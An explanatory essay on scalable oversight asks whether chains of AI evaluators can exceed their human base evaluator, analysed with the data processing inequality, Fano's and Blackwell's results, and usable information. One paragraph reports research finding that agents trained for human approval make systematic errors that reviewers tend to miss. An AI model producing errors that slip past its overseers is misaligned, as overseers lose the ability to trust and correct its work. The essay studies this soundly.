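# Whether information-theoretic limits stop recursive evaluation from exceeding its base evaluator

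## Recursive evaluation and the claim that it is capped by its human base

Recursive evaluation is a way of judging work that people cannot judge alone. A person checks some easy work, an AI system learns from those checks, and the person then uses that system to help judge harder work. Those judgments can train a second system to help with still harder work, and so on. AI safety researchers study this as a form of scalable oversight, because AI systems can produce long reports, large programs and research results faster than anyone can check them. It is uncertain whether any later evaluator in this process can be better than the person who made the first checks.

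Suppose an accountant rates a few thousand one-paragraph answers as right or wrong, each about a single page of a company's accounts. A model learns from her ratings to spot bad answers about single pages. Next she has to judge 300-page reports on whole companies. Rather than read each report in full, she has the model go through it page by page and list the claims that look unsupported. A second model learns from her rulings on a few hundred of these reports, then helps her judge something harder, a plan to merge two companies that relies on forty of the reports. She has read very little of the material the plan is based on. The accountant is the base evaluator, the human whose judgements start the chain. The target, which is what the evaluation has to get right, is whether the merger plan is sound.

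*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a real chain of roughly this shape, which OpenAI built to train the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Having people read a novel before judging its summary would have cost over fifty times as much per data point. Instead, a fixed rule cut each book into chunks, people wrote and compared summaries of the chunks, and the model learned from their summaries and comparisons. The model's chunk summaries were then joined to form the text for the next level, where people compared summaries of summaries. The labellers could judge quickly without having read the books. For about 5% of books, the result matched the quality of a human-written summary, but more often it left out important details or missed the broader context. Extra training on the chunks generally produced better-rated summaries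 one level up, though Wu and colleagues did not measure this systematically.

### Two schemes for building a chain

Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A reward model learns to predict a user's feedback and then scores an agent's behaviour while the agent trains. The user trains the first agent this way. In step k, agent k−1 helps the user evaluate outcomes while agent k trains, for instance by summarising material or solving a sub-problem the user gives it. If agent k is to write a fantasy novel, its helpers extract the plotline, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. The scheme assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, and it requires each helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. The user does a smaller share of the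 evaluation at each step. Leike and colleagues left open whether the mistakes of agent k−1 grow into larger mistakes in agent k or training can reduce them.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI agent, and combines the answers. The agent learns to imitate the whole team, and the human then forms a better team with copies of the improved agent. At first the agent answers at random, so the team is effectively just the human. The agent learns the simple answers that the human can give unaided, then slightly harder ones that the human can assemble from those. If all goes well, the final agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how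 the human splits questions and combines the results, and nothing outside the process defines it.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in the human's place. In one problem, the agent sees a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and has to find where an item lands after dozens of shuffles. The algorithm can only look up the result of a single shuffle or split a longer sequence in two, finding where the item lands after the first half and then following it from there through the second. The agent learned the task almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. Across the five problems, it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. These results clearly show that a chain of evaluators can exceed its base evaluator. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results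 are not evidence that people can split up interesting real-world questions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists both schemes among the current mechanisms for scalable oversight, along with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An agent that learns from such judgement will make systematic errors, and because it was trained for human approval, they will tend to be errors that human reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues think recursive reward modelling and debate may not fix this, since neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

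### The sceptical claim

A stronger sceptic holds that better engineering could not help, even in principle. The accountant's second model learned about sound mergers only from her rulings. She made those rulings using her own judgement and the first model, which had learned only from her ratings. On this view, both models merely sort, compress and recombine her judgements. That processing can make the judgements easier to use, but it cannot add information they lacked, however many rounds are run and however large the models or computing budget. If the accountant cannot tell a sound merger from an unsound one, no later evaluator built from her verdicts can either.

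Some researchers hold versions of this claim. In a 2025 essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote that when an expert's opinion of an action supplies the reward, the result is usually "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) states the idea mathematically. Rodriguez Dominguez argues that even with endless data and perfect training, "a learner cannot recover information that never passes through this channel", where the channel is human labels, rankings and text. He divides the loss into random errors, systematic bias, and distinctions that the labels are too coarse to express.

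*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* takes the opposite view, that there is no theoretical obstacle to exceeding one's teacher. It argues that people record things they cannot themselves predict. A nurse notes blood pressures all day without being able to forecast the next one, and a system that learned to predict those notes really well would have to understand blood pressure better than the nurse does.

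The two camps disagree partly because they have different evaluators in mind. The sceptic means evaluators built by reusing human verdicts, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes from rewards based on a model's own statistics, stored reference answers or observable results. A human wrote the nurse's notes, but they record information about the patient. Even the book-summarising chain is a poor match for the photocopy comparison, because the text of each novel reached the final summary through the models, not through the labellers who judged it. The sceptic can reply that a novel's text does not determine what makes a summary of it good, and that this standard did come from the labellers. The argument can't go further without a definition of "know more".

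### Entropy, mutual information and Markov chains

Information theory supplies one. Suppose rain tomorrow is as likely as not. The uncertainty is then one bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. The name for this quantity is entropy, and for a target V whose possible values v have probabilities p(v) the definition is

H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

Lopsided odds mean less entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

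Now let a radio forecast be right nine times in ten, whether or not rain comes. A listener who hears it still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the rain, so the forecast has removed 0.53 bits. That reduction is the mutual information between the weather and the forecast. For a target V and an evaluator's output E,

I(V;E) = H(V) − H(V|E),

where H(V|E) is the average uncertainty about V that remains once one has learned E.

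A neighbour hears the forecast and passes it on, but reverses it one time in ten. The neighbour's version is right 82% of the time (81% when both are right, plus 1% when both are wrong and the mistakes cancel out), and it carries only 0.32 bits of information about the weather. The weather, the forecast and the neighbour's version form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Anyone who already has the forecast therefore learns nothing more about tomorrow's rain from the neighbour. The data processing inequality implies that the neighbour cannot raise the figure above the forecast's 0.53 bits, however cleverly they process the forecast. A barometer could raise it further, because it would give the neighbour information about the weather that doesn't come through the forecast, and the three quantities would no longer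 form a Markov chain.

Rodriguez Dominguez models human-supervised training as a chain of the same kind, running from the target to the human signal to the trained model. He explicitly assumes that all the information about the target available in training passes through the human signal. He says that retrieving documents and running code can supply information about the target from outside that signal, and that his limit disappears where they supply enough.

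### What "the human" might mean

The sceptic's claim also leaves "base evaluator" loosely defined. The term might mean a single quick judgement, the full record of every judgement the evaluator gave, or the conclusion she would reach after unlimited reflection. A chain can exceed one of these and fall far short of another.

A single quick human judgement is easy to beat. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect people's direct answers to reflect mostly fast, heuristic thinking, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while taking two question-answering tests, one of them timed. They did substantially better than the assistant did alone and than they did unaided. Information theory doesn't prevent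 such gains, because one right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and almost anything can add to it.

The full record is much harder to exceed. An evaluator would need information about the target that no possible analysis of all the accountant's ratings and rulings could yield. On this reading, the sceptic can appeal to a theorem. But the record can contain patterns the accountant never noticed. For example, tabulating her ratings might reveal that answers about lease costs were wrong nine times in ten. A model that learns this pattern has exceeded the accountant but not her record. The record also grows with each step of the chain, because every ruling she makes with a model's help adds another of her judgements. The second model therefore draws on more than the first batch of ratings.

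Unlimited reflection is the most demanding base and the least clearly defined. Irving and Askell imagine a person who has had their biases pointed out, has all the knowledge in the world and can think for as long as they like, and they define alignment as "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are unsure that the concept is well defined for actual humans. If it is, and if the target is what the person would want on reflection, then the base and the target are the same, so exceeding the base is meaningless and the only question is how close a chain can come to it. Iterated amplification aims at this base, at least in ambition, because it uses a huge team of copies of the human as a substitute for one human with a very long time to think.

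When the target is factual, it matters what the reflection includes. An accountant whose reflection includes all the world's knowledge knows how much stock is in the warehouse, but an accountant given only more time to reflect never will, and a clerk exceeds her by spending an afternoon counting it.

### Missing information and missing computation

The clerk has more information than the thinker, which is easy to confuse with having more computation. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by thinking about it. With 365 days about equally likely, the uncertainty is roughly 8.5 bits, and an hour of hard thought doesn't reduce it. Most people can't say what 48,317 times 90,264 is either, but the question determines the answer, so the entropy is zero and they lack only the computation. Irving and Askell distinguish the same two reasons why people answer badly. A question about medical malpractice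 may require knowledge of medicine and law that the person doesn't have, while chess or designing the best transit system may require too much computation.

Mutual information measures whether a reader is missing information, but not whether the reader has enough time to find it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a long list of zeros with a single 1 at an unknown position. If the list has a million entries, it contains all of the roughly 20 bits needed to specify that position. But a reader with time to check only a thousand entries has a 0.1% chance of finding the 1. More search time would greatly improve the reader's chances without adding any information to the list.

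*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case from proofreading. A bibliography entry, complete with authors, title, journal and year, looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. A checker who reads only the citing paper must therefore return the same verdict in both cases, and adding checkers who read the same pages does not help. Somebody has to search the literature to find out whether the work exists. Li and colleagues put the share of biomedical papers with such a phantom reference at roughly 1 in 277 for the opening part of 2026.

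The accountant's merger plan probably contains some questions that need only more computation and others that need new information. A chain of models might settle whether the figures in the forty reports are consistent with one another, even if she could not get through the arithmetic in a lifetime, because the reports contain all the figures to be compared. But ten more rounds of models reading the same reports will not reveal whether the listed stock is really in the warehouse, because the reports do not contain that information.

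## The data processing inequality and its premises

Whether the listed stock is really in the warehouse makes a convenient target for stating the theorem. Let V be 1 if the stock is there and 0 if it isn't. The accountant gives a verdict H, and a second evaluator, which sees her verdict and nothing else, produces an output E. (A bare H stands for the human's judgement, while H with brackets, as in H(V), is still entropy.) The three form a Markov chain, V → H → E, because E depends on the warehouse only through the accountant's verdict. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

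I(V;E) ≤ I(V;H).

The theorem holds however E is produced from H. The second evaluator may be a lookup table or a very large neural network, and it may use randomness. In slides for a course at Duke University, Xie summarizes the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

### The proof

The proof uses conditional mutual information. I(V;E|H) is the average number of bits that E adds about V for someone who already has H, and it is never negative. A person who learns both H and E ends up with the same total whichever comes first, which is the chain rule for mutual information:

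I(V;H,E) = I(V;H) + I(V;E|H)

I(V;H,E) = I(V;E) + I(V;H|E).

In the chain V → H → E, someone who has H gains nothing from E, so I(V;E|H) is zero. Equating the two lines then gives

I(V;H) = I(V;E) + I(V;H|E).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(V;E) cannot exceed I(V;H). Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves the theorem this way and adds that it applies "in the absence of additional information sources". That qualification matters for AI evaluators, which often have such sources.

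The same line shows that the loss is exactly I(V;H|E), the number of bits about V that the original verdict would add for someone who has only the second evaluator's output. The two sides are equal when this is zero, meaning that E keeps all the information about V in H. An evaluator that translates the accountant's verdict into French loses nothing. Neither does one that omits the time of day she gave it, assuming the time is unrelated to the stock.

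A Markov chain read backwards is also a Markov chain, so a second bound holds: I(V;E) ≤ I(H;E). The second evaluator can't have more information about the warehouse than about the accountant's verdict. If a model has learned the accountant's judgements badly, it will have little information about the stock, however good she is.

### An 80% judge and a 90% copyist

Suppose the stock is as likely to be there as not, and the accountant is right 80% of the time in either case. Her verdict reduces the uncertainty from one bit to about 0.72 bits, so it carries about 0.28 bits of information about whether the stock is there.

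The second evaluator copies her verdict correctly 90% of the time and flips it otherwise. Its output is right when she is right and it copies her verdict (72%), or when she is wrong and it flips her verdict by mistake (2%). Accuracy therefore falls from 80% to 74%, and the information falls from 0.28 to about 0.17 bits. Perfect copying would have preserved both, but the second evaluator could not get above 80% accuracy using the verdict alone.

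Further levels extend the chain to V → H → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ. Applying the inequality at each link gives

I(V;H) ≥ I(V;E₁) ≥ I(V;E₂) ≥ … ≥ I(V;Eₙ).

If every level copies the one before with 90% reliability, accuracy is about 69% after two copyists, 60% after five and 53% after ten, when only 0.003 bits of information remain. *Strong data-processing inequalities* quantify this loss. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) explain in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* that a copyist that flips a yes/no signal with probability δ keeps at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information in it. With a 10% error rate, each level keeps at most 64%, so the information declines exponentially.

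How quickly information declines depends on the kind of noise. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2014) reports a far slower decline, roughly in proportion to (log log n)/(log n) after n relays, for a chain of relays that pass on a continuous signal with limited power through Gaussian noise. Without noise, information need not decline. The basic inequality rules out an increase in information but does not determine how much is lost at each level.

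Shrinkage can even be useful. Polyanskiy and Wu describe work by Boyen and Koller on a program that tracks a hidden, changing state from a noisy observation at each step. The program has to round off its estimate every time to keep the calculation manageable, but the randomness in how the state changes shrinks the old rounding errors at every step, so the total error stays bounded. Leike and colleagues left open a similar question, whether one agent's mistakes grow or shrink in the next. Unlike the tracker, however, the chain of copyists gets no new observations.

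Real evaluators don't have to form a chain in which each receives only the previous one's output. If E₂ receives the accountant's original verdict as well as E₁, it can recover the full 0.28 bits, in which case information rises from one level to the next. It can't exceed 0.28 bits, because every level's output is still produced by processing H, so even all the outputs together satisfy I(V;E₁,…,Eₙ) ≤ I(V;H).

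### From missing bits to errors

People usually care about an evaluator's error rate more than its bits. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, connects the two. Suppose V has M possible values, someone guesses V from E, and the guess is wrong with probability P. Then

H(V|E) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1),

where h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of a yes/no question whose answer is "yes" with probability P. The right-hand side splits the remaining uncertainty into two questions. One is whether the guess is wrong, which is worth at most h(P) bits. The other arises only when it is wrong, and asks which of the M − 1 other values is correct.

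Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe Fano's inequality as the oldest tool for proving impossibility results that hold for every algorithm, and arguably still the most versatile. For a yes/no target, M − 1 is 1 and the second term vanishes. The accountant's verdict leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so h(P) must be at least 0.72 and P at least 20%. For the copyist's output, P must be at least 26%. In both cases, simply trusting the signal achieves exactly the minimum error rate.

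With more possible answers, the floor can be far below the lowest achievable error rate. Suppose one entry in a ledger of 1,024 is false and each is equally likely to be the one, which makes 10 bits of uncertainty. If the accountant's notes hold 4 bits about which entry it is, 6 bits remain, and any evaluator that has to name an entry from her notes will be wrong at least half the time. Her notes might name the right entry half the time and a random wrong one otherwise, which comes to almost exactly 4 bits and a 50% error rate. They would also hold 4 bits if they always narrowed the search to 64 equally likely entries, but a guess among those would be wrong 98% of the time.

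### What a garbled signal is worth

The statistician David Blackwell showed that the copyist's output can't be better than the original verdict for any purpose, at least for an ideal decision-maker. The output's lower bit count alone doesn't prove this, since even two signals with equal bits can differ this much in usefulness.

A signal is a *garbling* of another if a random process can produce it from the other without using V. The copyist's output is a garbling of the accountant's verdict. One direction of Blackwell's theorem is that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision and payoffs. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give the short argument that anyone who has the original can garble it herself and then act as she would have on the garbled version, so having the original leaves her no worse off.

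The converse is harder to prove. If one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem, then the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for targets with two possible values and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a more general treatment and also showed that, with two possible values, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses.

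Suppose a buyer earns £1 million by buying the stock if it is there and loses £3 million if it isn't. With no information she shouldn't buy. If the accountant, who is right 80% of the time, reports that the stock is there, buying has an expected profit of £200,000. The accountant reports this half the time, so the verdict is worth £100,000 on average. If the copyist reports that the stock is there, buying has an expected loss of £40,000, so the buyer stays out whatever the copyist reports, and the copyist's 0.17 bits are worth nothing. If the possible loss were £1 million instead of £3 million, the verdict would be worth £300,000 and the copy £240,000. The copy's value relative to the original depends on the decision, but it never exceeds the original's value.

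An evaluator with more mutual information about the target can be a worse guide to action. Rauh and colleagues construct a target with three possible values. Two of them reward the right action, and the third gives no reward for any action. One signal carries about 0.31 bits about the target and gives an expected reward of 1/2. Another carries about 0.66 bits but gives only 3/8, because much of its information is about the value with no reward. This can't happen along the chain V → H → E, where each output is a garbling of the one before, but it can happen between evaluators from different chains.

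Blackwell's decision-maker is very capable, though. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) point out in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that she has to know or estimate both the prior odds and how the signal depends on the truth. She also has to find the best response to whatever she sees. A real buyer may well do better with a one-page summary than with 300 pages of the accountant's working papers, even though the summary is a garbling of the papers.

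### Single cases instead of averages

These results all concern averages over a probability distribution. A particular merger plan happens once, and it is not obvious what distribution it came from. Andrei Kolmogorov's approach avoids this problem by measuring the information in a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. The first million binary digits of π have very low complexity, because a short fixed program can print them given the number of digits, which takes about 30 bits to specify. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits.

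The algorithmic mutual information between two strings is the saving from describing them together:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

Leonid Levin proved that processing can't increase this quantity by much either. In a paper first published in 1984, Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, offers a grim comparison: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a version of the result with an explicit allowance for the program f that does the processing:

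I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the strings. If the processing is random, gains are possible but very unlikely. The probability of gaining d bits is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵈ, so each further bit halves the bound.

The term K(f) matters for AI evaluators because a program can itself contain information about the target. A program could ignore x and print y. Its output would contain everything about y, and the inequality would still hold, because such a program has to be about as long as the shortest description of y. A large language model is a program with billions of stored numbers, which it acquired from its training text. If that text contained information about the target, the algorithmic inequality allows the model to add it. In the probabilistic version, the Markov chain no longer holds in this case, because E depends on V through the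 model's stored numbers as well as through H.

The algorithmic version is hard to apply to an actual evaluator. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, explains that K is not computable. One can keep finding shorter programs for a string, but no general method can tell how close they are to the shortest. The constant c can also exceed the information in a single yes/no verdict, so the inequality is informative only for long targets, such as the correct verdicts on 100,000 reports.

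It also takes no account of time. Levin notes that his paper mostly ignores the speed of computation. A short program that searches all possible proofs would eventually confirm any provable theorem. A system that proves thousands of hard theorems may therefore create almost no algorithmic information, even though mathematicians would value the proofs highly.

### An evaluator that also reads the item

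So far the second evaluator has received only the verdict. In practice it usually also receives the item being judged, X, such as a report, a proof or a program. The chain V → H → E then fails, because E depends directly on X, and X may contain information about V. Suppose a person judges whether proofs are valid and is right 80% of the time, on proofs that are valid half the time. The person's verdicts carry 0.28 bits of information about validity, while a program that reads the same proofs and checks every step correctly gets the full 1 bit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program doesn't get its information from the person.

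To cover evaluators that read the item, the inequality has to be conditional on it:

I(V;E|X) ≤ I(V;H|X).

This holds if E adds nothing about V for someone who already has both the item and the human's verdict. The proof is the same as before, with X as something known throughout. Adding I(V;X) to both sides gives an equivalent form,

I(V;X,E) ≤ I(V;X,H),

in which the ceiling is what the item and the human's judgement contain together.

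That ceiling can be much higher than the human's own level. In the warehouse example, suppose that a perfect reader of the company's report could tell whether the stock is there 90% of the time. The accountant hasn't read the report. She judges from a phone call and is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the report's. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the stock is there, and her verdict carries 0.28. Together they carry 0.64, so she adds only about 0.11 bits to the report. An evaluator that has both can therefore have more than twice her information without violating the inequality. It is still right only 90% of the time, since it should follow the report whenever the two disagree, but it can better tell which answers to doubt. It is right about 97% of the time when the report and her verdict agree and 69% when they don't.

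Conditioning can also increase the human's contribution, as Chodrow notes of mutual information in general. If the accountant's note reads "the opposite of what page 12 implies", it may be decisive for someone who has page 12 and worthless to anyone else.

When the item fully determines the answer, H(V|X) is zero. Both sides of the conditional inequality are then zero, so it does not limit how much an evaluator can outperform the human.

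The inequality takes H as given, which is a problem for chains where a model helps the human before she judges. Rauh and colleagues distinguish garbling a channel's output, which never helps, from altering its input, which sometimes does. In their example, a channel reports one of two states perfectly and misreports the other 10% of the time. Swapping the states before they enter the channel raises the expected reward for one particular decision from 1.4 to 1.45, because the errors then reduce the reward less. A model that lists a report's unsupported claims for the accountant also changes the input to her judgment. The inequality limits what anyone can extract from her verdict afterwards, but not how much the model's help can improve that verdict.

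### What the sceptic has to assume

The sceptic's conclusion is that no later evaluator can judge better than the human at the base. The theorem supports it only with four premises:

1. The open target: V is still uncertain given the item, so H(V|X) is greater than zero.
2. No side channel: beyond what the item contains, later evaluators learn about V only through the human.
3. Unlimited computation: whoever uses a signal can extract everything in it that bears on V.
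4. The full record: H is the whole set of human judgements that went into the chain, including those the human made with a model's help.

The theorem still gives a ceiling when a side channel supplies outside evidence S, such as a clerk's count of the stock. The ceiling rises by I(V;S|X,H), the number of bits S adds about V for someone who already has the item X and the human's judgements H. The rise is zero if the count only confirms what the report and the accountant had already established, but an accurate count of stock that nobody was sure about can raise the ceiling enough to allow certainty about V.

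The inequality itself holds however much computing power an evaluator has, but the sceptic must assume unlimited computation to move from "E contains no more information than H" to "E is no more useful than H". If computation is limited, a model that spots a pattern in the accountant's rulings, like the one about lease costs, can be far more useful than the raw rulings. Some researchers have proposed measures of usable information that account for an observer's limited computing power.

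The full record is included because two observations together contain at least as much information about a target as either one alone, a basic property of mutual information listed in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. The 0.28 bits in a single verdict therefore do not limit a model that learned from 10,000 verdicts.

Including more of the accountant's rulings and writings in H makes it more plausible that later evaluators learn only through her, but it also raises the ceiling. Like the nurse's notes, her files may be full of facts that she recorded but never understood. An evaluator could use those facts to outperform her on every question asked and still contain no more information than the files.

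Even when all four premises hold, the theorem doesn't rank the evaluators below the ceiling. A copyist that preserves all of the accountant's 0.28 bits satisfies the inequality, and so does one that loses nearly all of them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* makes the same point about methods of learning from data, calling information conservation "largely non-discriminating" between methods under the same ceiling.

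## Questions whose answers can be computed

The sceptic's first premise, an open target, fails for many questions. The steps of a proof settle whether it is valid, and the figures in the forty company reports settle whether they agree with one another. In such cases V = f(X) for some fixed function f. Each item then allows only one value of V, so H(V|X) = 0, and for any evaluator's output E

I(V;E|X) = H(V|X) − H(V|X,E) = 0 − 0 = 0.

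The same subtraction gives zero for the human's judgement H, so the conditional inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. It holds whether the evaluator is always right and the human only guesses, or the reverse.

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't, but his method did not reveal any factors. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on a blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and reached the same number, all without speaking. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

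Let X be the number and V whether it is prime. Although Lucas corrected Mersenne, neither verdict adds any bits about V beyond those in X, because X determines V. Both sides of the other form of the inequality, I(V;X,E) ≤ I(V;X,H), therefore equal H(V), so the bound already allowed certainty in 1644, when Mersenne gave his verdict.

These entropies do not measure how uncertain a person actually is. About one in 23 odd numbers of this size is prime, so someone who knows only the number's approximate size and that it is odd has about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about whether it is prime. In theory, seeing the 21 digits removes that uncertainty, because they determine the answer, but most people who read them would still not know whether the number is prime.

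### Odds on a fact of arithmetic

The sceptic can reply that before 1876 a mathematician could have given the number a 1 in 23 chance of being prime. She was uncertain, and probability is the usual way to describe uncertainty. If the theorem used her probability, the target would be uncertain again and the limit would apply.

Her odds of 1 in 23 break the rules of probability. A statement that is true in every possible case has probability 1, and the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 is the same in every possible case. Anyone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic should therefore be certain that the number is composite, even before doing any calculation. She is uncertain because she has not worked out everything that follows from what she knows.

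One could still accept her odds and treat whether the number is prime as an unknown, like the weather. Suppose a computer reads the number, tries one divisor after another and reports that the number is composite. She expects such reports to be right nearly every time, so her uncertainty falls from 0.26 bits to almost none. By her odds, the report adds information about V beyond what the number and every human verdict on it provide. The inequality holds only when E adds no such information to X and H. Here computation acts as a side channel, so the Markov chain fails and the inequality does not apply.

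So the limit doesn't help the sceptic, whether the reasoner is ideal or real. It holds for an ideal reasoner, who was never uncertain about the answer, but it doesn't follow for a real reasoner, who is uncertain.

### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers ran into this problem in logic. A standard measure of the information in a statement P is its improbability, INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P). The statement that a die shows six has probability 1/6, so it carries about 2.6 bits, while a logical truth has probability 1 and carries none. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is a logical truth. This seems to imply that no valid deduction adds information, and therefore that nobody has learned anything from a proof.

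D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, trace the argument over this result. The name comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1973 set "an equally disquieting scandal of deduction" beside the older scandal that nobody could justify induction. Michael Dummett objected that on this view anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory already knows all its theorems, and added, "Obviously, this is nonsense". Carl Hempel had accepted the result in 1945. He held that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing beyond the postulates of geometry, though it may be psychologically new to someone who had not noticed that they imply it.

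Hempel's answer suggests that a conclusion seems new only because the reader failed to see it, and that a sharper reader would not find it new. Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would let us see what follows from what just by looking. For simple logic, with only "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table is such a notation. But it has one row for each combination of true and false, so a table for 100 separate statements has more than 10³⁰ rows. For logic that also has "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure gives the right answer about every inference. D'Agostino and Floridi ask in what sense premises "contain" a conclusion that nobody can feasibly extract from them.

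Hintikka proposed two measures of information. Depth information is what an unlimited reasoner would find in a statement, and deduction never increases it. Surface information is what a definite procedure can calculate, and deduction can increase it. His scheme still counts all of propositional logic as uninformative, because truth tables eventually settle every question in it. D'Agostino and Floridi find this implausible and grade deductions by the suppositions they require. For example, say an invoice was paid from either the London budget or the Paris budget, the director signs every London payment, and the director signs every Paris payment. To show that the director signed for this invoice, one supposes that London paid, then that Paris paid, and finds a signature in both cases. Neither supposition is among the premises. Without such suppositions, a procedure can check what follows in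 time proportional to the square of the input's length. Allowing nested suppositions up to any fixed depth takes longer, but the time remains polynomial. All of propositional logic is recovered only when the depth is unlimited. On this view, a deduction can be informative, and it is more informative the deeper the suppositions it needs.

Logics of knowledge have the same difficulty, called logical omniscience, which *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces to Hintikka's 1962 book. In these systems, a person who knows one thing also knows whatever it implies. By that rule, everyone who knew arithmetic in 1644 would have known Cole's factors. In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) calls the rule "patently untrue in practice". He also recalls an eminent physicist who demanded to know how computing could increase information when Shannon's theory forbids it. The sceptic asks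 almost the same question about evaluators, and Abramsky admits he could not answer the physicist very convincingly at the time.

Abramsky's later answer relies on the difference between describing a number and having it. "The smallest prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1" and "193,707,721" refer to the same number, but only the second is useful to someone who wants to do the division. A program with its input is a description of the first kind. Running it produces the second kind, which takes steps and memory. Abramsky also notes that which form counts as the answer depends on the user, since some people want the product of 3 and 5 and others want the factors of 15. He did not think a systematic theory of what computation gains in this way existed yet.

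The data processing inequality in Kolmogorov's version of information theory puts no limit on how long the processing can take. *Bounded Turing Reductions and Data Processing Inequalities for Sequences* (Case, 2016) extends this inequality to infinite sequences. A short program that tries every divisor in turn can compute Cole's factors from the number he factored, so by this measure, too, his three years of Sundays produced almost no information.

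### What a limited reader can extract

A measure that gives Cole some credit has to include the reader's limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build them into the definition of entropy. Let F be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. (Xu and colleagues write this set as a script V, and call their measure V-information.) Each method f takes an item x, or no item at all, and returns a probability for every possible value of the target. The reader's uncertainty is the average penalty under the best available method, where the penalty is larger the less probability the method gave to the true answer:

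H_F(V|X) = min over f in F of the average of −log₂ f[x](v).

H_F(V) is the same quantity when the methods receive no item. The usable information is the difference between the two,

I_F(X→V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V|X).

The one condition on F is that the reader may always ignore the item, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If F contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

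Xu and colleagues illustrate it with encrypted messages. Suppose that half of an army's letters announce an attack, and that anyone who reads a letter in plain text can tell whether it does with 95% accuracy. The plain text then gives that reader about 0.71 bits of usable information. The army encrypts its letters with RSA, a common scheme with a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. A reader with unlimited time could work out the private key from the public one by factoring a large number, so the encrypted letter and the plain one contain the same Shannon information about the attack. But someone who can only read ordinary prose gets nothing from the encrypted letter. If t stands for decryption,

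I_F(t(X)→V) ≈ 0.71 and I_F(X→V) ≈ 0.

Processing has raised the usable information from zero to 0.71 bits. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to training data, says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording. Shannon's theorem remains true of mutual information, but the encrypted letters are a counterexample to a similar theorem for usable information.

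Usable information does have a ceiling, though. Limited methods cannot beat unlimited ones, so H_F(V|t(X)) is at least H(V|t(X)). If F includes a method that simply quotes the correct base rate, H_F(V) equals H(V). Putting these together gives

I_F(t(X)→V) ≤ I(V;t(X)) ≤ I(V;X),

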